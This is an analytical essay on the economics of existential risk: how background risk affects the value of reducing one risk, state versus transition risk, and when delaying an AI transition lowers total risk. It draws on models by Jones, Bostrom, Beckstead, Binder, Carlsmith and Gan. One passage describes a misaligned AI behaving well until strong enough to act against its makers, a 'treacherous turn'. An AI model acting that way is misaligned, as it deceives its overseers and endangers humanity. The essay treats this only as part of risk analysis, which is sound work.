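The opposing argument is that avoiding one cause of death achieves less when another may kill the same person. If the heart condition kills with probability q, cutting the risk of a fatal accident by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by only 1 − q points. When both risks fall in the same period and the person does not care about leaving money to others, this exactly cancels the dead-anyway effect of the heart condition. If they do care about bequests, money keeps some of its value after death, so the dead-anyway effect is weaker and the heart condition reduces what they will pay to lower the accident risk. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, reached this conclusion under assumptions they consider reasonable, and found that background financial risk also reduces the value of a statistical life. The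 reductions can be substantial when the background risks are large but are negligible when they are small, so they think that ignoring background risk rarely causes much bias in practice.

Both effects appear in the extinction example. A second hazard reduces the gain from removing the first by 29%, from 16.7u to 11.9u, because the future is likely to be shorter. But it reduces the share of utility worth giving up by only 14%, from 16.7% to 14.3%, because extinction would also end the sacrifice. This dead-anyway effect is likely to persist for humanity as a whole, which has no heirs and cannot buy insurance from outsiders. If society had to make the whole sacrifice at the start, the effect would disappear and background risk would matter about twice as much.

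### Why high total risk can weaken the case for reducing one risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord discusses the arithmetic of combining risks, which is most striking when the risks are large. If humanity faces four independent risks of 50% each, its chance of surviving all four is 6.25%. Removing the risks one at a time raises this to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and then 100%. Each removal doubles the chance of survival, but the last adds eight times as many percentage points as the first.

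Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses the same reasoning to criticize a well-known estimate of the value of biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological extinction by 1% of its current level. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and left out all other extinction risks. Thorstad adds these back. If b is the biological risk per century and h is the total risk per century, the programme saves an expected

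10¹² × 0.01b/[h(h − 0.01b)]

years of life. Since 0.01b is tiny compared with h, this is almost inversely proportional to the square of the total risk.

The estimates below use one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three ranges for biological risk, between 0.005% and 0.014% a century.

| Cost per year of life saved | Total risk 1% a century | Total risk 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Programme lowers biological risk in every century | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
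| Programme lowers it in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Raising total risk 20-fold makes the permanent reduction 400 times as expensive per year of life, and the temporary one 20 times as expensive. Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. Governments often value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so by several of his revised estimates, reducing risk would still be a good use of public money. His criticism applies mainly to people who think both that total risk is very high and that reducing it is vastly more important than anything else.

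The effect is this large partly because Thorstad counts every future year of life equally. Background extinction risk matters less when later years count for less. With a discount rate of ρ = 1% a year, raising the background hazard from 0.01% to 0.2% a year (about 1% to 18% a century) would reduce the value of the future by only 16%.

High background risk reduces the value of removing a risk of fixed size, such as a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, but not the value of halving total risk. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, an account of another paper by Thorstad, explains that halving this century's total risk is worth 0.5v, where v is the value of a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. Halving a 20% risk removes ten times as many percentage points as halving a 2% risk, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long.

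One reader of Harris's summary objected that safe AI could permanently reduce the other existential risks. Another replied that if AI permanently cut the risk from 20% to 10% a century, the value of the future would rise only from 4v to 9v. That is far from the astronomical gains some people expect. Permanently halving a risk of 2% a century would add more, raising the value from 49v to 99v. These figures assume that the risk stays constant after the reduction. They would be much larger if the danger were temporary.

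### Trading one extinction risk for another

So far each project has removed a risk without creating one. AI might do both. In the second model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, introducing AI carries a single, immediate chance of extinction, and he calculates the largest chance that society should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. With η = 2, the limit is 4.9% if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the limit would still be only 7.1%, because utility has an upper bound. But if AI raised growth to 10% and also halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the limit would be 29%.

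Jones explains that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". If an individual faces an ordinary death rate of m a year and humanity faces an extinction hazard of δ a year, the individual survives T years with probability e^(−(δ+m)T). This probability depends only on the sum of the two rates, so a reduction in m offsets an equal increase in δ, while extra consumption gives no such offset.

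He applies this to medicine, but it applies even more directly to other extinction risks. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of extinction but reduced the annual extinction risk from engineered pandemics by the same amount, humanity's chance of survival would not change.

The same substitution works for a one-off risk. Add a background extinction hazard of 0.4% a year to Jones's model, keeping η = 2 and his other figures. The largest acceptable chance that introducing AI causes extinction is then:

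| What AI achieves if it goes well | Largest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | 5.2% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 7.8% |
| Background extinction hazard falls to 0.2% a year, growth unchanged | 8.6% |
| Both faster growth and the lower hazard | 13.2% |

Halving the hazard justifies more risk than infinite wealth does, but this comparison depends on the size of the hazard. If the background hazard were 0.1% and AI halved it, the limit on acceptable risk without faster growth would be about 2.4%, well below the limit for 10% growth.

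Caring more about the future strengthens the case for accepting risk from AI to reduce other hazards, but weakens the case for accepting it to raise consumption. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. A permanent cut in an extinction hazard would have the same effect as a cut in mortality because it enters his equations in the same place.

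Jones's planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse. People who hold that view should be reluctant to accept a higher extinction risk in return for better medicine, but it gives them no reason to object to replacing one extinction risk with a smaller one.

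Jones does not include this benefit in his 2023 working paper, where successful AI raises consumption and reduces ordinary mortality but does not change other existential risks. The abstract of *The AI Dilemma*, as published in 2024, likewise weighs faster growth against the existential risk from AI itself. His limits are therefore probably too low if AI would protect humanity from other catastrophes, and too high if it would make them more likely.

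### Background risk and spending on AI safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that society will develop AI and calculates how much society should spend to make AI safer. In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. Jones values the remaining life of an average American at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of its output on AI safety every year for ten years.

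Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But it was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The results depend heavily on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. They also depend on the value assigned to a life, and halving it to $5 million cuts the main estimate to 8.3%.

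The calculation treats AI risk almost in isolation. Jones says the discount factor, the weight on future utility, could account for other existential risks, which would make little difference if they are small. They would lower the estimate, because people saved from AI might die from something else.

Suppose the background extinction hazard is 0.4% a year, or about one chance in three over a century. Some people would die before the ten years were over, and those who survived would have less life to look forward to. If the value of a person's remaining life is spread evenly over the 30 years after that and discounted at 1% a year, worthwhile spending falls from 15.8% of output to about 14.8%. A hazard of 1% a year would reduce it to about 13%. So Jones is right that background risk matters little to his result, and much less than the uncertainty about whether the spending would work. It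 matters little because he counts only people now alive, most of whom will die of other causes within a few decades anyway.

If AI proved safe and then eliminated the background hazard, people would face that hazard only during the first ten years, and worthwhile spending would be about 15.4%. The better AI is at preventing other catastrophes, the more it is worth spending to make AI safe, because the future being protected is longer.

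This effect is much larger for anyone who cares about future generations. Counting one future generation, equal in size to the present population, raises Jones's estimate from 15.8% to 29.5%. Someone who gave equal weight to all future years would value the future at 500 years of utility if the background hazard were 0.2% a year, and at 5,000 years if safe AI reduced it to 0.02%. Preventing an AI catastrophe would therefore be worth ten times as much to that person if safe AI could also reduce the background hazard by this amount.

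## Risks that accumulate with time and risks that come with a change

In one of Jones's models, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when society introduces it. An asteroid could strike in any year, so the total risk grows for as long as humanity remains exposed. Risk that builds up over time seems to be a reason to leave the dangerous situation quickly, whereas risk that comes with a change seems to be a reason to prepare first, even if that takes longer.

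### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain state, and the total risk depends directly on how long that state lasts. He gave the example of a soldier who keeps his head above a parapet while an enemy sniper watches. His examples for humanity include asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural pandemics, and thermonuclear war in a world with no authority above national governments. A step risk is a discrete risk that comes with some necessary or desirable transition and vanishes once the transition is complete. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, since running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

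In chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, Ord calls step risks "transition risks", a term Bostrom also uses in an endnote. The EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with the distinction but notes that it appears earlier, for example in a 2013 essay by Nick Beckstead.

With a constant state risk of h a year, humanity survives T years with probability e^(−hT). With a transition risk of p, it survives with probability 1 − p, whether it makes the change this year or in fifty years, unless waiting alters p itself. If humanity spends t years in its present state, then makes a transition and faces a new hazard rate h′ afterwards, it survives T years in all with probability

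e^(−ht) × (1 − p) × e^(−h′(T − t)).

The hazard rate alone is not enough to tell which kind of risk people face. Suppose a transition takes ten years and its 10% risk is spread evenly over them. The hazard rate is then 1.05% a year, and a dangerous state could have the same rate. The two differ only when the duration changes. Completing the transition in five years would double the hazard rate and keep the total risk at 10%, while getting out of the dangerous state after five years would cut the total to about 5%.

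### Bostrom's argument for preparation

Bostrom asks whether we should want technology and political institutions to develop faster or slower while daily life continues at its usual pace. State risks are a reason to go faster, because a faster civilization spends fewer years exposed to them. This holds only if the next state is safer, and Bostrom makes the argument conditional on a realistic prospect of reaching an era with much lower existential risk. *What is existential security* explains that Ord calls a situation in which this risk is low and stays low "existential security".

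Bostrom argues that transition risks favour preparation. This does not follow from the definition alone, because the argument also depends on p falling while people wait. The EA Forum entry concludes only that there is no general presumption for or against postponing a transition. For AI, Bostrom gives two reasons to expect p to fall. Researchers would have more time to work on the control problem (how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend), and encouraging trends such as declining violence and closer international cooperation might continue in the meantime.

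Extra years help only if they lead to more preparation. Bostrom considers what would happen if people became more intelligent. AI would arrive sooner, but research on controlling it would also go faster, so the same amount of safety work might be done in less time. He contrasts this with a hypothetical new weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. People might need generations of experience to learn to avoid war, and greater intelligence might not speed up that learning much.

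Competition can also prevent people from using the time well. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of that threshold and lowers it on the other. So whether a delay reduces p depends partly on who is competing and under what rules.

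Bostrom's conclusion also requires the present state risk to be low. He thought an existential catastrophe within a decade was very unlikely if technology stayed as it was. A ten-year delay would therefore add little risk and might make later transitions much safer. He concluded that the speed of development matters mainly because it affects how well prepared humanity is for the key transitions.

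*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, reports Kenzi Amodei's objection to that judgment about state risk. The objection is based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something usually stops life from producing civilizations that spread through space. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, it is probably something other than AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers could still spread through space and be visible. The other risks would then be higher than they look. But the obstacle may lie in our past, for example in the origin of life, in which case it would not be evidence about present dangers.

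The last premise is that AI is mainly a transition that could end many state risks. Bostrom expects superintelligence to nearly eliminate natural risks and to make accidents with new technology less likely. His case that it would end wars and arms races is strongest if it forms a singleton, meaning one decision-making authority with no rivals. If several governments or companies controlled comparable systems, the risk of a major war could remain after the AI transition.

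AI could also protect humanity from other transitions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying superintelligence leaves humanity vulnerable to both state risks and the transition risks of other technologies. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk and advanced nanotechnology a 5% risk. If superintelligence comes first and makes nanotechnology safe, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 5% + 95% × 10%, or 14.5%. Bostrom notes that speeding up AI helps in this way only if it changes the order of arrival. He also concedes that facing an easier challenge first might improve the institutions needed for a harder one. If coping with nanotechnology reduced the later AI risk from 10% to 5%, the total would be 9.75%, and the argument for putting AI first would fail.

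### A test and some hard cases

One way to tell the two kinds of risk apart is to ask whether the risk would keep adding up if technology stood still for a century. This test follows from the definitions in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. A state hazard depends on the level of technology, so it continues when progress stops. A transition hazard depends on technology advancing, so it falls to zero. "Standing still" has to mean that the most advanced laboratories gain no new abilities, while everyone else can still copy, spread and use what already exists.

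Asteroids are a simple case, since the chance of a collision adds up every year unless people deploy better defences. Nuclear arsenals also pose a state risk, because the weapons and the disputes between their owners remain from year to year. This risk can change without any new invention. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) thinks the risk of nuclear war has increased because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a potential new arms race.

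A change can therefore create a state risk that lasts long afterwards. If Bostrom's hypothetical weapon existed and wars broke out every 50 years on average, the hazard rate would be 0.2% a year, and the chance of catastrophe over a century would be 18%. The EA Forum entry associates natural risks with states and human-made risks with transitions, and suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions because human-made risks are much larger. Nuclear weapons weaken this inference, since they are human-made but remain dangerous year after year.

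Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a frontier virology laboratory as an example of transition risk, because the research itself could cause a disaster. But once a dangerous method exists, more people may learn to use it over time. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.01% a year and rises steadily by 0.01 percentage points every decade as the tools spread. The risk over a century is then 5.8%, compared with 1% if the rate stayed at 0.01%. To prevent this increase, people would need to restrict access to the tools or build better defences, because stopping frontier research would not stop existing tools from spreading.

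A single misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, poses a transition risk if it either causes a catastrophe soon after launch or never does. But it might behave well until it is strong enough to act against its makers, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Suppose a newly deployed system has a 5% chance of being misaligned and, if misaligned, a hazard rate of 10% a year of causing a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then 3.2% after ten years and almost 5% after a century, but it never exceeds 5%. Because the total levels off, this is a delayed transition risk, even though the danger continues after technology stops advancing.

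Continuing misuse of widely available AI models is a state risk, meaning one that accumulates with time. If developers release a model that can help people make biological weapons, new users might try to make them each year, and the developers cannot recall the copies. At a hazard rate of 0.02% a year, the risk over a century is about 2%. Misalignment risk can also accumulate if companies keep training new systems by existing methods, because each new system might turn out misaligned even though the technology has not improved.

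A long series of increasingly capable AI systems is a series of transitions, though it can look like a state risk. If a new generation arrives every year and each carries a 0.5% risk, the total after 20 years is 9.5%, the same as from a constant annual risk of 0.5%. But the total would stop growing if no more capable generations appeared. Going through the same 20 generations in ten years would not reduce the total, and might increase it by leaving less time to prepare for each one. Over 100 generations, the total would reach 39% if each remained equally dangerous, but would never exceed 1% if each were half as dangerous as the one before.

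### When AI counts as a single transition

AI therefore has both kinds of risk. People might lose control of a new system when they first deploy it, and systems might cause harm for as long as people keep using them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* classifies superintelligence as a transition risk because existential risk would rise sharply after its creation. But the definition also requires the danger to fall afterwards, which needs a separate argument.

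Suppose that the background risk is 0.1% a year and that introducing AI now carries a 5% risk. Without AI, the risk over a century would be 9.5%. With AI, the total depends on the hazard rate afterwards:

| Hazard rate after AI, from all causes | Total risk over a century |
|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 5.9% |
| 0.05% a year | 9.6% |
| 0.1% a year | 14.0% |
| 0.2% a year | 22.2% |

AI has to cut the hazard rate roughly in half to leave total risk over the century unchanged. The new rate has to include the risks from misuse, later AI systems and any weapons AI helps people invent. If AI prevents natural pandemics but makes engineered ones easier to create, the hazard rate could be higher after a successful transition than before it.

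Later dangers might also arrive quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of new ideas and technologies compressed into a decade. It predicts that AI will bring a rapid succession of major challenges, including new weapons of mass destruction. Some of these challenges could create lasting state risks, as nuclear weapons did. The arrival of superintelligence would then be the first of several transitions to survive, with less time than usual to prepare for the rest.

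### Interactions and slow transitions

The distinction treats each risk separately, but one risk can make another worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains that Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe even though it might not directly cause one. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave great-power war as an example and guessed that ruling it out would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century. He also suggested that mass unemployment caused by AI could increase international tension and make humanity less able to handle other threats.

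Such interactions can change the case for delay. If governments believed that whoever built superintelligence first would dominate the world, they might threaten or attack each other's AI projects. The approach of the AI transition would then raise the risk of nuclear war before AI itself had gone wrong. If this tripled a background risk of 0.1% a year, each year of waiting would carry a risk of 0.3% instead. A war could also increase p by making governments hurry and neglect safety.

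The risk also depends on how long the transition lasts. Bostrom says superintelligence might be a step risk if the takeoff (the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence) is fast, lasting, for example, twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. A takeoff lasting years would leave time for theft, misuse and conflict while AI was already powerful but not yet reliable or able to protect humanity.

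Suppose a transition carries a 5% risk however long it takes, plus an extra hazard of 0.3% a year until it is complete. The total is 5.3% if it takes one year and 10.5% if it takes twenty. If the slower pace let people correct enough mistakes to reduce the 5% to 2%, the twenty-year total would still be 7.7%. With a smaller extra hazard, the slow transition could be safer.

How to classify a risk also depends on the timescale. Ord told Fitch that he pictures humanity walking along a narrow ledge, with a cliff on one side and a steep drop on the other. The walk is a transition, but people can fall at any point, so they are in a dangerous state until they reach the end. If they know where the ledge ends, they can compare the danger of hurrying with the danger of staying on it longer. Otherwise, they have to choose a pace without knowing how much longer they will be in danger.

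## Whether an earlier AI transition lowers total risk

Delaying AI gives people more time to make it safer, but prolongs humanity's exposure to the risks that safe AI might end. Delay lowers total risk only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the longer exposure adds.

### The timing rule

Let b be the background hazard rate before AI arrives and r the residual hazard rate afterwards. If AI arrives at time T, it causes an existential catastrophe with probability p(T). Humanity then survives until some later date H with probability

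e^(−bT) × (1 − p(T)) × e^(−r(H − T)).

The logarithm of this probability is −bT + ln(1 − p) − r(H − T). Waiting one more year lowers the first term by b and raises the last by r, a net cost of b − r. If the extra year cuts p by a small amount Δ, the middle term rises by about Δ/(1 − p). So waiting lowers total risk only if

Δ > (b − r)(1 − p).

If the AI transition carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and other sources add a risk of 0.1% a year until the transition and none after it, then delaying the transition by a year lowers total risk only if it cuts the AI risk by more than 0.09 percentage points.

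With the same numbers, launching AI now gives humanity a 90.0% chance of survival. If a ten-year delay cuts AI risk from 10% to 5%, the chance rises to e^(−0.01) × 0.95, or 94.1%. If the delay cuts AI risk only to 9.5%, the chance falls to 89.6%. The delay breaks even if it cuts AI risk to about 9.1%.

The factor 1 − p appears because delay forgoes AI's protection only if AI would have gone well. People who are more pessimistic about AI therefore need less safety progress to justify waiting. At p = 50% the threshold is 0.05 points a year, and at p = 90% it is 0.01. A higher residual risk also lowers the threshold, because AI then offers less protection. If r is greater than b, the threshold is negative, and delay lowers total risk even if AI gets no safer.

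Applying the rule one year at a time can be misleading. Suppose safety research achieves nothing for nine years and then halves the 10% risk in the tenth. Under the rule, none of the first nine years of delay is worthwhile, but the whole delay raises the chance of survival from 90% to 94.1%. A delay can also be too long. Even if waiting eventually made AI perfectly safe, a background risk of 0.1% a year would give humanity less than a 90% chance of surviving a wait of more than 105 years, so launching now with a 10% risk would be better. Binder derived the rule for the case r = 0 and made both points in general form.

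### Beckstead's model and the 2008 survey

In *Differential Technological Development*, a 2015 post for Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead asked how much AI risk would have to rise to cancel the benefit of getting AI sooner. The post was an early formal treatment of the problem, written when Open Philanthropy was planning its funding of science and work on catastrophic risks.

Beckstead took his numbers from a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe AI would make the remaining risk negligible.

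| AI arrives sooner by | Other risk avoided | Proportional rise in AI risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 points | 3.3% |
| 5 years | 0.82 points | 16.5% |
| 10 years | 1.65 points | 32.9% |

A 16.5% proportional rise would take AI risk from 5% to about 5.8%. The model does not estimate how much AI risk would rise. In Beckstead's example, if it took 20 more years of research to halve AI risk from 5% to 2.5%, each year of speed-up would add an average of 0.125 percentage points of AI risk. That is less than the 0.16 points of other risk it would avoid, so faster AI would make extinction less likely. If ten years of research were enough, each year of speed-up would add 0.25 points, and faster AI would make extinction more likely.

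The break-even point also depends on how AI risk compares with the other risks. If AI risk is a tenth as large as the rest, it would have to rise by 59% to cancel the benefit of a five-year speed-up. If it is ten times as large, a rise of 0.6% would be enough.

Beckstead added and subtracted the risks instead of multiplying survival probabilities, but this makes little difference when AI risk is only 5%. The survey is a bigger weakness, since he had little confidence in its estimates and guessed that the participants were unusually worried about catastrophes. He also noted that their 5% figure presumably depended on when they expected AI to arrive and how much preparation they expected before then.

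The 14 points for other risks have a similar problem. If participants expected AI to arrive in 2050 and end the other risks, all 14 points would fall in the 35 years before then. The background risk would be 0.4 points a year instead of 0.16, and the case for speed would be more than twice as strong.

Beckstead's other caveats concerned the model itself. Risks from future technology are unlikely to be spread evenly over the century, and AI might not remove them all. Nobody knew how much extra preparation would help, or whether its returns would rise or diminish. The model also left out who would develop AI first and how much computing hardware would be available by then. He concluded only that the net effect of faster AI was unclear.

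### How safe AI should be before launch

Binder's model gives a target level of safety. It assumes that people could build superintelligence at any time, that a safe system would remove all later risk, and that p falls by a constant proportion k each year. A year of waiting then cuts p by about kp, so waiting is worthwhile until p falls to

p* = b/(b + k).

If AI risk falls by 10% a year and background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches about 1%. If AI risk starts at 10%, waiting until then would take 23 years and raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 96.7%. The initial AI risk affects how long the wait is, but not the 1% threshold.

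People who care about something narrower than humanity's survival will accept a higher AI risk at launch. A government that saw a 1% annual risk of its own destruction would want to launch when AI risk fell to about 9%. Binder therefore warned that publishing a safety technique could backfire if it led such a government to launch while the risk was still too high for humanity as a whole to accept.

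Someone who counts only people now alive would replace b with those people's death rate. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), puts this rate at about 0.75% a year, which would make the target about 7%. He considers ignoring future people a glaring moral omission. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom makes the same objection to Bostrom's paper on timing.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese guessed that superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would cut this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put the combined risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 0.003% a year. If these were the only other dangers, delaying superintelligence by a year would remove about 300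 times as much risk as it added.

But apart from AI, the largest dangers in Ord's list come from other new technologies. McAleese put their combined risk at about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and concluded that faster AI might lower total risk if these dangers were larger than AI risk or increasing. Spread evenly over the century, this 8% would raise background risk to about 0.09% a year. At p = 50%, the threshold for delay would then be about 0.05 points a year, still only a twentieth of the assumed safety progress.

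The result depends mostly on the guess that AI risk falls by one percentage point a year. At that rate, it would be best to wait the full 50 years until the risk reached zero. But the last few points may be harder to remove than the first few. McAleese thought that a growing number of researchers and better knowledge of what the first superintelligence would look like might offset these diminishing returns. If AI risk instead fell by 2% of its remaining level each year, it would also drop by one point in the first year, but the best delay would be about 120 years, and AI would still carry a 4% risk at the end of it.

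McAleese also concluded that delay tends to lower total risk when AI risk is high relative to the sum of the other risks. This is true if AI risk falls by a constant proportion each year, because a larger risk then falls by more percentage points. But if research cannot reduce AI risk, then even a large risk is no reason to wait for safer AI.

### Whether delay makes AI safer

If background risk is 0.1% a year, even slow safety progress justifies delay. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses this figure and concludes that delay is worthwhile if it cuts AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He thinks this is quite easy for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades, because the first years of extra research would solve the easiest problems.

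He also criticizes supporters of a pause who would continue it even if AI risk were 1% or less, whatever the rate of safety progress. At 1% risk, a year's delay has to remove about a tenth of the remaining risk to be worthwhile. Requiring something like a formal proof of safety before launch could therefore raise total risk.

Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. A month of delay in this period lowers future hazard by adding safety knowledge, but prolongs exposure to the AI systems that already exist. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Most of the main figures come from the AI Futures Project, which has proposed ways of pacing AI development. In Gan's model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of catastrophe (a cumulative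 hazard of 1.39).

In this scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. A month's delay at the start therefore prevents about 0.12 of cumulative hazard and adds only 0.002. The hazard added by a month's delay grows as systems become more capable, while the hazard still ahead shrinks, so from about month 16 pausing raises total risk. Under the timing rule, the danger from existing AI systems would be part of b. Even at the start of Gan's scenario, that danger is 28 times as large as a background risk of 0.1% a year.

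A 12-month pause at the beginning would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the computing power freed from other research went to safety. A later pause can be better under some assumptions. If the productivity of safety research tripled as AI advanced and half of early safety knowledge went out of date, the best time to pause would be after about nine months, and the remaining risk would be 27%.

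Gan chose the 8.3% to make the model match the AI Futures Project's judgment that regulation could cut the risk to 40%, so these figures do not show that pausing works. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would only prolong the exposure.

The timing rule also assumes that delay applies to everyone. If one developer stops and a rival continues, AI may arrive almost as soon, built by the rival. In Carlsmith's example, a country believes that the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. Slowing down alone would raise the risk by 10 percentage points, and slowing down together would cut it by 40. Each country might then prefer to go slowly if it expected the other to do the same. This could work even if the countries were not equally worried about AI, but a country that thought the danger was imaginary would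 rush anyway.

Developers may also join a race because each thinks it will be more careful than the others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two states competing to build AGI, gives Elon Musk's founding of xAI as an example. In the model, safety increases with research time, with diminishing returns. If everyone enters the race for this reason, they may all have less time to make their systems safe.

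Delay could also raise AI risk if computing power and algorithms kept improving. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, because progress might be explosive once the pause ended and people would have had less experience with weaker systems. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of research. A laboratory that paused for a year and then put its usual half of its computing power into research would at first advance twice as fast. It could instead keep its original pace with an eighth of its computing power and use the rest for safety. The extra hardware therefore increases the danger only if people use it to catch up.

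Better algorithms could also let others overtake a developer that paused. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half years. He expects progress to slow during a pause, and thinks that international controls on computing power could probably prevent dangerous projects for at least a few years.

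*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting AI development by restricting both computing power and algorithms, because if only one were restricted, AI could keep improving through the other. Without restrictions on algorithms, ordinary consumer computers might eventually be powerful enough to run dangerous AI. AI risk might therefore fall during the first years of a pause and rise later, as more people became able to build the systems the pause was meant to prevent.

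### Whether the other risks come before or after AI

Background risk may also change during a delay. Bostrom expects it to increase as other powerful technologies emerge, and warns that a pause would prolong exposure to AI systems that already exist. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise because AI could spread dangerous abilities faster than people can build defences. He sees this as a reason for any pause to start earlier, and it is his main source of doubt about whether a long delay would help.

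Suppose background risk starts at 0.1% a year and rises by 0.05 percentage points every year, while AI risk starts at 10% and falls by 0.5 percentage points a year. Delaying the AI transition then lowers total risk for the first eight to nine years. After that, each year of delay adds more background risk than the AI risk it removes.

Launching AI earlier avoids only the background risk that would have fallen between the earlier and later launch dates, so the average risk over the century can be a poor guide to how much risk is avoided. Beckstead gave the example of atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building objects atom by atom. If this technology were due in 2060 and AI in 2050, launching AI even sooner would not change the risk from atomically precise manufacturing, since AI would already be available to help by 2060.

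But a short delay could matter a lot if it changed which of two technologies arrived first. Suppose another technology will arrive in eight years with a one-time 5% risk that safe AI would eliminate. Background risk is otherwise 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by half a percentage point a year. A seven-year delay would raise humanity's chance of survival from 90.0% to 92.8%. A ten-year delay would lower it to 89.4%, because humanity would face the other technology without AI's help. Nobody knows when such technologies will arrive, so a planner would have to weigh the safety gained from each year of delay against the chance that one of them would arrive that year.

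People could also delay the other technology. McAleese favoured slowing all dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would give safety researchers more time without exposing humanity to new threats. This would require even more coordination than an AI pause. It may be easier to lower background risk directly. If AI systems well short of superintelligence improved vaccines and disease surveillance enough to cut b from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the threshold for delay would also fall by half. Protective uses of today's AI can therefore strengthen the case for delaying more dangerous AI.

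### How much protection AI would bring, and for how long

McAleese argued that an aligned superintelligence would reduce other existential risks to very low levels by definition, because it would be powerful enough to do so and would pose no danger itself. But people might not use it to prevent every catastrophe, especially if rival governments controlled separate systems. Beckstead thought nuclear and other advanced weapons could remain very destructive after AI arrived, while biological weapons might become much less dangerous. Carlsmith expects superintelligence to make humanity much safer eventually but would not be surprised if the first years after its arrival were still dangerous.

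Dangers that last only for the first years after AI arrives should count towards p. Suppose AI brings ten years of unusual danger, with a total risk of 3%, whenever it arrives. Launching it earlier does not avoid this 3%, and delay reduces it only if people use the time to make those years safer. The r in the timing rule is the hazard rate after those years.

The time horizon doesn't affect the timing rule if r is constant and AI would arrive before the horizon on either schedule. But someone who cared only about the next 20 years could avoid all the AI risk by postponing AI until year 21, even if this made later centuries much more dangerous.

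The horizon matters most when the alternative is to do without AI for ever. If background risk stays at b, AI raises the chance of surviving H years only if

p < 1 − e^(−(b − r)H).

With no residual risk, the limit on acceptable AI risk approaches 100% as the horizon lengthens. Binder likewise concluded that if background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch superintelligence however dangerous it is, because extinction is otherwise certain.

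The table shows the largest acceptable AI risk when b = 0.1% a year. The last column compares the average number of years humanity would survive, which is 1/b without AI and (1 − p)/r with it.

| Residual risk per year | Survival for 100 years | Survival for 1,000 years | Survival for 10,000 years | Average length of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
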